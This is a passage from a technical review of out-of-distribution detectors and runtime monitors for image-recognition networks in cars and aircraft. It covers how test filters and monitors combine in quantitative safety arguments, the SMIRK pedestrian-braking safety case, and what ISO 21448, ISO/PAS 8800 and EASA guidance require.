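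A team that sets aside failures on heavy noise can therefore make a good case that this monitor would catch similar images in use. It can't make the same case for failures on moderately blurred images, which the monitor measures as close to the training data even though the network gets them wrong. Moderate blur is also more likely than heavy noise to occur in use, especially near the edge of the operational domain.

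In fog, the main problem was that the OOD monitor needlessly rejected images. The network was right on about 71% of images in heavy fog, and the monitor rejected 94% of the ones it got right. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are relatively rare. Fog is also outside their operational domain, which requires clear daylight. Their operational domain monitor had no weather data, so only the OOD monitor could enforce that requirement.

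Some detectors fail even on images that look nothing like the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images in a set. Three popular methods that compare the network's internal features with those from training each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. One of the three, Mahalanobis distance, accepted every plain black, white and grey image with a network called ConvNeXt but rejected them all with a different network.

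That second combination was also the best overall at rejecting natural photographs of unfamiliar objects, but it accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals. The network had learned a class for sea lions, which look similar. A team therefore needs to test the exact combination of detector and network it will deploy, on both blank images and close lookalikes.

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, compared 16 monitors and found another weakness. They scored each monitor by the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits scored 1.00 at detecting pictures of clothing, but one trained on clothing scored only 0.49 at detecting digits, probably because it had learned to rebuild complicated images and could easily rebuild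 simple ones too.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a general trade-off in which no single method excels at detecting both inputs near the training data and inputs far from it. A team could use several detectors, but each one adds needless rejections.

A detector can also judge a series of images together. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, trained a network on simulated driving scenes at dawn and tested it on other conditions, such as night, fog and winter. They measured how well an added part of the network could rebuild each image. The results for dawn and the other conditions overlapped for single images, but no longer overlapped when the researchers averaged the results over 50 images.

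Those 50 images covered ten seconds of driving. A car at 40 miles an hour travels about 180 metres in that time, far more than it needs to stop. Sämann and Gross expect that a higher frame rate would shorten the delay. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over several time spans, because some changes are sudden, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, while others are slow, such as plants growing around a farm robot. A ten-second average suits slow changes, but it could detect a bank of fog too late for a car driving into it.

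### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores and thresholds won't solve the basic problem. An OOD detector should estimate whether an input came from a different distribution. Most common detectors instead measure how uncertain the network is about the label, or how far its internal features are from those it produced in training, and either measurement can be normal for an input from a different distribution.

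A classifier learns only the features that help it distinguish its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on the distance between features scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5.

Detectors that rely on a network's uncertainty can reject familiar inputs and accept unfamiliar ones. The network may be uncertain about a familiar photograph because it contains several objects and more than one label is correct. It may also be confident about an unfamiliar object that closely resembles a known class. Li and colleagues tested uncertainty-based detectors across 14 ImageNet classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, and found that they accepted over 60% of unfamiliar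 images on average.

One of their examples, a set of striped textures that they treat as out-of-distribution, is weaker than it looks. They report that detectors did no better than chance on it, but Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that many of the pictures show zebra stripes, and zebra is an ImageNet class. Accepting a zebra is correct, so those pictures make the detectors look worse than they are. The experiment with cats and dogs doesn't have this flaw.

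Larger networks learn more features and so detect unfamiliar images better, but progress is slow. Li and colleagues also trained networks to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. The improvement doesn't justify that loss in a car that needs to read signs in light rain.

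Generative models may seem to avoid the problem, because they estimate how likely an image is under the training distribution. But a low likelihood isn't enough to show that an image came from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is out-of-distribution are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{in-distribution})}$$

A generative model of the training data gives only the denominator of this fraction, because the numerator depends on what unfamiliar inputs look like, which the training data doesn't show.

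Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives 2 and −2 the same likelihood. But if both kinds of input are equally common, a value of 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar. A detector that uses the perfect model scores about 0.86. If the model's centre is moved far to the left of 0, it fits the familiar inputs badly, but the detector's score rises to about 0.92 because it now always rates higher values as more likely to be unfamiliar.

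The bad model does better only because the unfamiliar inputs all lie on the right. If some lay on the left, it would miss them. The example therefore suggests that no detector is best for every kind of unfamiliar input. Engineers who can name the likely kinds, such as fog or a blocked lens, have information that the training data lacks and can use it to choose a detector.

### Whether a monitor need only catch errors

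A monitor could be useful even if it doesn't measure whether inputs are OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a monitor's purpose is to reject wrong outputs, wherever the inputs came from. By that standard, low confidence on a familiar but ambiguous photograph is a good reason to reject the output, and the monitor should accept an unfamiliar image that the network handles correctly. Developers can also measure success by counting the errors a monitor catches on labelled images, without deciding where the training distribution ends.

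The choice of standard affects which monitor looks best. When the researchers compared six monitors across their 54 scenarios, the monitors ranked differently at catching errors than at detecting unfamiliar images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) similarly reports that methods designed for out-of-distribution detection generally do worse at detecting a network's errors.

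Weiss and colleagues found that the autoencoder and the monitors based on the network's confidence miss different kinds of input. On digits that a person could read in two ways, the confidence-based monitors scored about 0.96 and the autoencoder scored 0.62. On pictures of clothing, the confidence-based monitors scored about 0.79 and the autoencoder scored 1.00.

An error monitor that relies on the network's internal values can fail when an unfamiliar input disturbs those values. In the runway experiment, heavy noise raised the network's error rate to 0.816, and the error monitor caught only about 6% of the errors (0.047 of the 0.816). The OOD monitor caught all of them. Dario and colleagues therefore still want an OOD monitor to remove clearly abnormal images before using the error monitor for finer distinctions among the rest.

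They also restrict the term "OOD monitor" to detectors that examine the input without using the network's features or outputs. By that definition, most of the detectors that Li and colleagues criticise are error monitors, and their objections to feature distance and uncertainty don't apply to the runway study's OOD monitor. Their objection to generative models partly applies, because the runway monitor also estimates only what is common in the training data. It missed most of the errors under medium frosted blur because the blurred images had ordinary values for all four properties.

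Adding the error monitor helped only a little with that blur. Together, the two monitors left a residual hazard of 0.275 out of 0.386 and needlessly rejected 21% of the images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers seldom evaluate a system on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, although this would be more realistic. The runway study tested both kinds of input together and found that the monitors rejected too many good images for a safety-critical system. Looser thresholds would reject fewer good images but let through more of the inputs that testing had set aside.

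## How filtered tests and runtime detection combine in a safety argument

The inputs that a validity filter and a runtime monitor treat differently determine whether the monitor can make up for the test failures that the filter removed.

### Four combinations of filter and monitor

The filter either keeps or discards an input, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it.

| | Monitor accepts it in use | Monitor rejects it in use |
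|---|---|---|
| **Filter keeps it in testing** | The system uses the network's answer, and the test results count inputs like this | The system uses its fallback, even if the network was right |
| **Filter discards it in testing** | The system uses the network's answer, but the test results leave out inputs like this | The system uses its fallback, so the network's answer doesn't matter |

In the carmaker example, the training set has hardly any pictures of snow, so the filter discards a snowy stop sign that the network missed, and the test report omits the failure. If the monitor rejects snowy signs on the road, the car slows down or hands over to the driver. If the monitor accepts them, the car may miss a stop sign as the network did in testing, and nobody reading the report would expect that failure.

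The dangerous combination is therefore an input that the filter discards and the monitor accepts. Let $K$ be the set of inputs that the filter keeps and $A$ the set that the monitor accepts. The dangerous combination cannot occur if

$$A \subseteq K$$

which means that the monitor accepts only inputs that the filter would have kept. This condition is a deduction from what the two checks do, not a rule taken from a standard or a published study. The same reasoning gives a limit on how often a wrong answer gets past the monitor:

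$$\Pr(\text{accepted and wrong}) \leq \Pr(\text{kept and wrong}) + \Pr(\text{discarded and accepted})$$

When the condition holds, the last term is zero. The failure rate on kept inputs is then enough to bound the risk from wrong answers, as long as those inputs represent real use. The monitor may also reject inputs that the filter keeps, which causes some needless rejections, but the argument still holds.

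If the generator changed the correct label of a discarded test, as when Sinvad turned a 5 into a clear 1, the monitor should accept the image, and the tester should correct the label and keep the test.

A tester can also become part of the filter, without anyone noticing, by dismissing some of the remaining failures by hand. The tester won't be there to reject similar images when the car is driving.

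### One detector for both jobs

The simplest way to meet the condition is to use the same detector in testing and on the road. Suppose the detector gives higher scores to inputs that look less familiar. The filter discards inputs that score above one threshold, and the monitor rejects inputs that score above another. The condition holds as long as the monitor's threshold is no higher than the filter's.

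Researchers have used SelfOracle both to filter tests and to detect failures at runtime, though in separate studies. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a runtime monitor for a simulated car. In 72 simulations with conditions such as darkness, rain and snow, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the cases in which the car crashed or left the road, up to six seconds in advance. Its false alarm rate in normal conditions was 1%.

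Riccio and Tonella later used SelfOracle as a test filter, with a threshold meant to discard only one ordinary image in 10,000. A monitor that rejects one ordinary image in 100 is stricter, so a team that used these two settings with the same trained autoencoder would meet the condition.

The team could easily break it later by loosening the monitor. Suppose the team had also used the stricter setting in testing. If passengers then complained that the car kept slowing down for no reason, an engineer might loosen the monitor to one rejection in 10,000. The monitor would then accept images that the filter had discarded, although the network and the test report hadn't changed. Loosening the monitor is therefore a reason to rerun the tests.

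Filtering tests and monitoring at runtime with the same detector and threshold doesn't guarantee the same decisions. SelfOracle can use several successive images to score the current one, whereas a test generator often supplies a single altered image. A monitor that averages its scores over time could accept a strange frame that the filter would discard when scoring that frame alone.

A shared detector also makes the same mistakes in testing and at runtime. SelfOracle discarded most of DeepXplore's readable digits, so as a monitor it would needlessly reject similar images, and the filtered tests would not show whether the network could have handled them. It kept all 18 unreadable digits, so as a monitor it would let the network label similar images. The test report would include these 18 failures, but a tester who sees an almost blank picture reported as a misread 5 will probably dismiss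 it. That recreates the dangerous combination in which a failure is ignored in testing and the monitor lets similar images through.

### Two different detectors

A team could instead choose a monitor that works differently from the filter, hoping that each will catch some of the other's mistakes. The condition would no longer hold automatically, so the team would have to measure how often it fails.

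Riccio and Tonella's results on house numbers show how much two detectors can differ. DAIV and SelfOracle used similar autoencoders and the same training images, but of 100 house-number images that DeepXplore had altered, DAIV kept 51 and SelfOracle kept 99. If DAIV were the filter and SelfOracle the monitor, at least 48 of the 100 images would be discarded in testing and accepted in use. With the roles reversed, at most one image would be discarded in testing and accepted in use, but the monitor would reject 49.

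The human assessors agreed with each other about 68 of the images, and DAIV discarded 41 of those. The assessors could read a number in 31 of the 41 but not in the other ten. SelfOracle accepted at least 40 of the 41. The images that DAIV discarded and SelfOracle accepted therefore included readable house numbers, which a camera might well record, as well as images with no right answer.

To measure the gap, the team only has to run the monitor on every test that the filter discarded. If the monitor accepts none of 300 independent examples, its true acceptance rate for inputs of that kind could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to inputs from the generator that made the examples.

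Another option is to install the filter in the car alongside a second detector and accept an input only if both accept it. This meets the condition, and the second detector can still catch the filter's mistakes. But it also causes more needless rejections, which were the main problem when Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for their runway detector.

Some test filters can't run after deployment. The filter for SmartInside AI's power equipment compares each altered photograph with its original, but a photograph from a real inspection has no original. A team with a filter like this has to measure the gap between the filter and its runtime detector.

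### Giving discarded failures a second use

A failure that provides little information about the network may still be a good test of the monitor and the fallback. Dola and colleagues point out that ordinary software separates the code that checks inputs from the code that does the main work, and that testers have methods designed for those checks. The procedure below, which they do not propose, applies the same idea to a monitor.

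1. The team saves every discarded failure, along with the reason for discarding it and the settings that produced it.
2. It runs the monitor on each one.
3. If the monitor accepts an input that could occur in use, the team either changes the monitor or puts the failure back into the network's results.
4. If the monitor rejects the input, the team recreates the same condition in a full simulated drive and checks that the fallback keeps the car safe.

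The fourth step needs a whole drive because a single image can show that the monitor rejects fog but not that the car stops in time. Each test also needs an expected result, as the robustness tests in DO-178C do. For the white-out photograph of an insulator, the software should report that it can't give an answer.

This brings back only part of the work that filtering was supposed to save, because the second step is automatic and people need to look only at the images that the monitor accepts. If a generator produces 10,000 invalid images and the monitor rejects 9,900, people have 100 to look at. If the monitor accepts 5,000, looking through them would take much longer, but the team would also learn that its monitor can't support the argument.

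The discarded failures should not also determine the monitor's threshold, or the test will only show that the monitor has learned those particular examples.

### How much a good test result can prove

A formula from Kläs and colleagues puts numbers on this argument. Let $p$ be the chance that a network fails dangerously on an input within its intended scope, and $q$ the chance that an input is outside that scope. In their example, a dangerous failure is a missed stop sign with no warning. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is the failure rate outside the scope, the overall chance of a dangerous failure is

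$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) = p(1-q) + p_{\text{out}}\,q$$

Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst and set $p_{\text{out}}$ to 1:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) \leq p(1-q) + q$$

If the result has to stay at or below a target $T$, rearranging gives the highest failure rate that the tests may show:

$$p \leq \frac{T-q}{1-q}$$

With a target of 0.002 and a $q$ of 0.0005, $p$ can be at most about 0.0015, because inputs from outside the scope account for a quarter of the target. Kläs and colleagues also require 99.99% confidence in the test result. If $q$ were zero, the network would have to miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images of stop signs. With a limit of 0.0015, a similar calculation allows only a little over 100 misses.

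If $q$ is greater than 0.002, the limit on $p$ is negative, so no test result is good enough, even if the network never fails within its scope. The team then has to reduce $q$, for example by restricting where the car may drive, or stop the system from acting on inputs outside the scope.

The assumption that the network always fails outside its scope is pessimistic. ResNet50, for instance, read about 93% of Chinese signs correctly without training on any. A team could instead use a measured failure rate for conditions it can name and sample, such as Chinese signs, but not for conditions that nobody has thought of.

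A validity filter can cause a serious error in this calculation. Suppose snow is within the intended scope and makes up 0.1% of use, but a filter based on the training images removes every snowy test. The team measures a $p$ of 0.0015 on what remains. Snow is missing from $p$, and it is missing from $q$ as well because the carmaker has promised that the car works in snow. If the network fails on all snowy images, the real total is

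$$0.0015 \times 0.9985 + 0.0005 + 0.001 \approx 0.003$$

This is 50% more than the target allows, although the team has met the target by its own figures. The calculation therefore has to include everything the filter discards, unless the system will never encounter it.

### Giving the monitor credit

A monitor can bring the total down. If it catches a share $m$ of the inputs outside the scope, the limit becomes

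$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) \leq p(1-q) + q(1-m)$$

Here are the highest permissible values of $p$ for a target of 0.002.

| Chance of input outside the scope, $q$ | Share the monitor catches, $m$ | Highest permissible $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| 0.0005 | 0.495 | 0.0017 |
| 0.004 | 0 | None |
| 0.004 | 0.9 | 0.0016 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0010 |

The value of 0.495 comes from Kläs and colleagues. Their sign reader is meant for German roads, and they assume that half of all out-of-scope use happens because the car has left Germany. If a GPS check catches 99% of those cases, it catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope use.

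Kläs and colleagues are willing to count the GPS check in the calculation because engineers can estimate how well it works, but they consider it "questionable" to count an advanced detector that judges whether an input looks unfamiliar. Developers have no representative examples from outside the scope, so they can't measure how many such inputs the detector catches, though they have plenty of examples from inside the scope to measure how often it rejects inputs needlessly. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence, but leave them out of the calculation.

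This is a serious problem for a team that discards failures and relies on an OOD detector to cover them. If the detector gets no credit in the safety argument, $m$ is zero, and the table's third row shows what can happen then. Testing the detector on the discarded failures doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it measures how many of one generator's images the detector catches, not how many of the unfamiliar inputs on real roads.

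The team can make progress by redefining "outside" to mean any input that the filter would discard. Let $q$ be the share of such inputs in use, $m$ the share of those that the monitor rejects, and $p$ the failure rate on inputs that the filter would keep. This goes beyond what Kläs and colleagues propose, but the algebra is the same. The dangerous combination is now an input that the filter would discard but the monitor accepts, and its chance is $q(1-m)$. If the monitor accepts only inputs that the filter would keep, $m$ is 1 and this term is zero.

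With this definition, the team can measure the term on ordinary recordings from its cars without labeling the images, because the filter and the monitor can both run automatically. If the filter discards 1,000 of a million independently sampled images and the monitor rejects 800 of those, the remaining 200 are the dangerous combination, with a frequency of about 0.0002. The permissible $p$ is then about 0.0018. The recordings can't include conditions that have yet to arise, so Kläs and colleagues' objection still applies to those. Inputs that look normal but come from outside the scope, such as a French sign, would also need their own term.

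The calculation so far leaves out the risk that the fallback fails after a rejection. If the monitor rejects a share $r$ of all inputs and the fallback fails dangerously with probability $f$, the total rises by $rf$. For example, if the monitor rejects 1% of inputs and the fallback fails dangerously one time in 20, the total rises by 0.0005, as much as the original $q$.

A safety argument can also count the failures that a monitor catches inside the scope. In Kläs and colleagues' example, a monitor flags 85 of about 200 such failures, which is more than 40%, but they count only 30% at 99.99% confidence. Together with the GPS check, this reduction raises the permissible $p$ to about 0.0025.

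Errors in the test labels reduce the permissible measured rate again. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong label may hide a dangerous failure, it falls to 0.0015. Test generators can add such errors whenever they change what an image shows but keep its old label.

### A safety case for pedestrian braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine learning part of SMIRK, a braking system that includes an OOD detector. SMIRK makes an emergency stop when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a simulator, and its operational domain is deliberately small: country roads in clear daylight, speeds of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

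The process starts when the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it reports one, an autoencoder compares that part of the image with the training images. If the image looks too unfamiliar, SMIRK doesn't brake and the driver stays in control.

This fallback makes sense for needless braking, one of the two hazards the team identified. If SMIRK brakes hard for something that isn't a person, the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The other hazard is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. The detector runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so all it can do is cancel braking. It therefore protects against needless braking, but it can't reduce the risk of missing a pedestrian and may increase it.

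The unfamiliar objects were simple shapes, such as cubes and pyramids, that might appear on the road. They were outside the training distribution for pedestrians but inside the operational domain. An independent team tested the system on images of pedestrians and shapes that the developers had kept out of training.

| | Limit | Network alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
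| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

With the runtime detector, SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid and met both of its limits, including the limit on false detections, which it would have failed otherwise. But the detector rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians and 307 false ones, or about nine correct detections for every false one.

Most of these rejections involved a male construction worker, who accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 correct detections that the detector rejected. The test images also included a child and a woman in business clothes, and the woman accounts for only 13. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group, which is true of the network without the detector. With the detector, children account for only 249 of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres. The training images showed people in casual and business clothes, so the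 worker's clothing may have made him look unfamiliar. But a car should expect to meet someone like him on a country road, and the team had listed road workers as part of the operational domain.

A single mistaken rejection can matter a great deal in SMIRK, because an object that the detector rejects once stays rejected. In the full simulated drives, however, four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios featured the construction worker, and SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all four. The mistaken rejections may have occurred at positions or angles that these drives didn't include.

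One requirement limits how often SMIRK may miss a pedestrian at least twice in a sequence of five images. The written requirement allows this in 1% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. The detector raised the measured rate from 0.13% to 2.3%, so SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

In the safety case, the detector supports the claims that SMIRK rejects inputs unlike its training data, monitors its inputs and outputs well enough, and responds acceptably when something is wrong. Thirteen simulated drives with simple shapes such as pyramids test these claims, and SMIRK passes each one by not braking. The drives are a good example of using unfamiliar inputs to test a monitor and its fallback together, but they don't show how many unfamiliar objects, such as deer or plastic bags, the detector would catch on a real road. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how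 to specify unfamiliar inputs for simulated data.

The team also had to choose how much of the image the detector would process. Using the whole image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog but couldn't detect the shapes. It could detect them when it processed only the area around the detected object, except at very close range, so the team turned it off for anything nearer than 10 metres. A car that had to detect both fog and strange objects would probably need two detectors.

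### What standards and guidance ask for

Borg and colleagues built their safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine learning component is safe. Its six stages produce 34 pieces of evidence. Developers describe the operating environment at the start. In the last stage, they record the errors they expect and argue that the system can detect bad inputs and outputs and respond acceptably. According to Kläs and colleagues, AMLAS also calls for monitoring the assumptions behind the argument and the uncertainty of the network's outputs.

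Hodge and colleagues, two of whom helped write AMLAS, state that nobody can assume a safety guarantee still holds once a system leaves its operational domain. They want the system to keep checking its safety requirements in use and to log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. Developers should also decide in advance how the system will respond to an alert and how they will correct the problem. This log could help a team find out whether failures it discarded in testing recur on the road.

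ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that Borg and colleagues used in draft form, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a system perceives its surroundings badly. Developers test the dangerous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones. They add any they find to the known scenarios and must estimate how likely the system is to meet those still undiscovered. A generated failure that could happen on the road seems to count as a newly found scenario, in which case a filter shouldn't remove it before someone has assessed the risk. The process covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

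The standard's definition of the operational domain also doesn't support filtering tests by training data. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes the definition as referring to the "specific conditions" for which engineers design a driving system. Those conditions can include snow even if the training set contains none.

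ISO/PAS 8800 extends car safety standards to AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends that developers base their safety requirements partly on a definition of the input space and partly on weaknesses found in operation. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which proposes its own monitor, says the standard calls for processes to manage unpredictable behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs.

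A team using ISO/PAS 8800 still needs a target such as the 0.002 in Kläs and colleagues' example. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the standard assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that no one has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. Without a target, a team can calculate how much risk the filter and monitor leave but can't judge whether that risk is acceptable.

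Aviation rules are at an earlier stage. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. An earlier report by EASA and Daedalean discusses out-of-distribution inputs in its safety assessment, and also discusses runtime monitoring for a system that looks for other air traffic.

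EASA's framework distinguishes the operating conditions for the whole system from those for the part that contains the network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the framework gives only limited guidance on deriving the second from the first. For a runway detector, developers would have to work out for themselves how "clear daylight" for the aircraft translates into limits on the brightness and contrast of the detector's images. Until they do, they can't check whether the filter and the monitor enforce the same limits.
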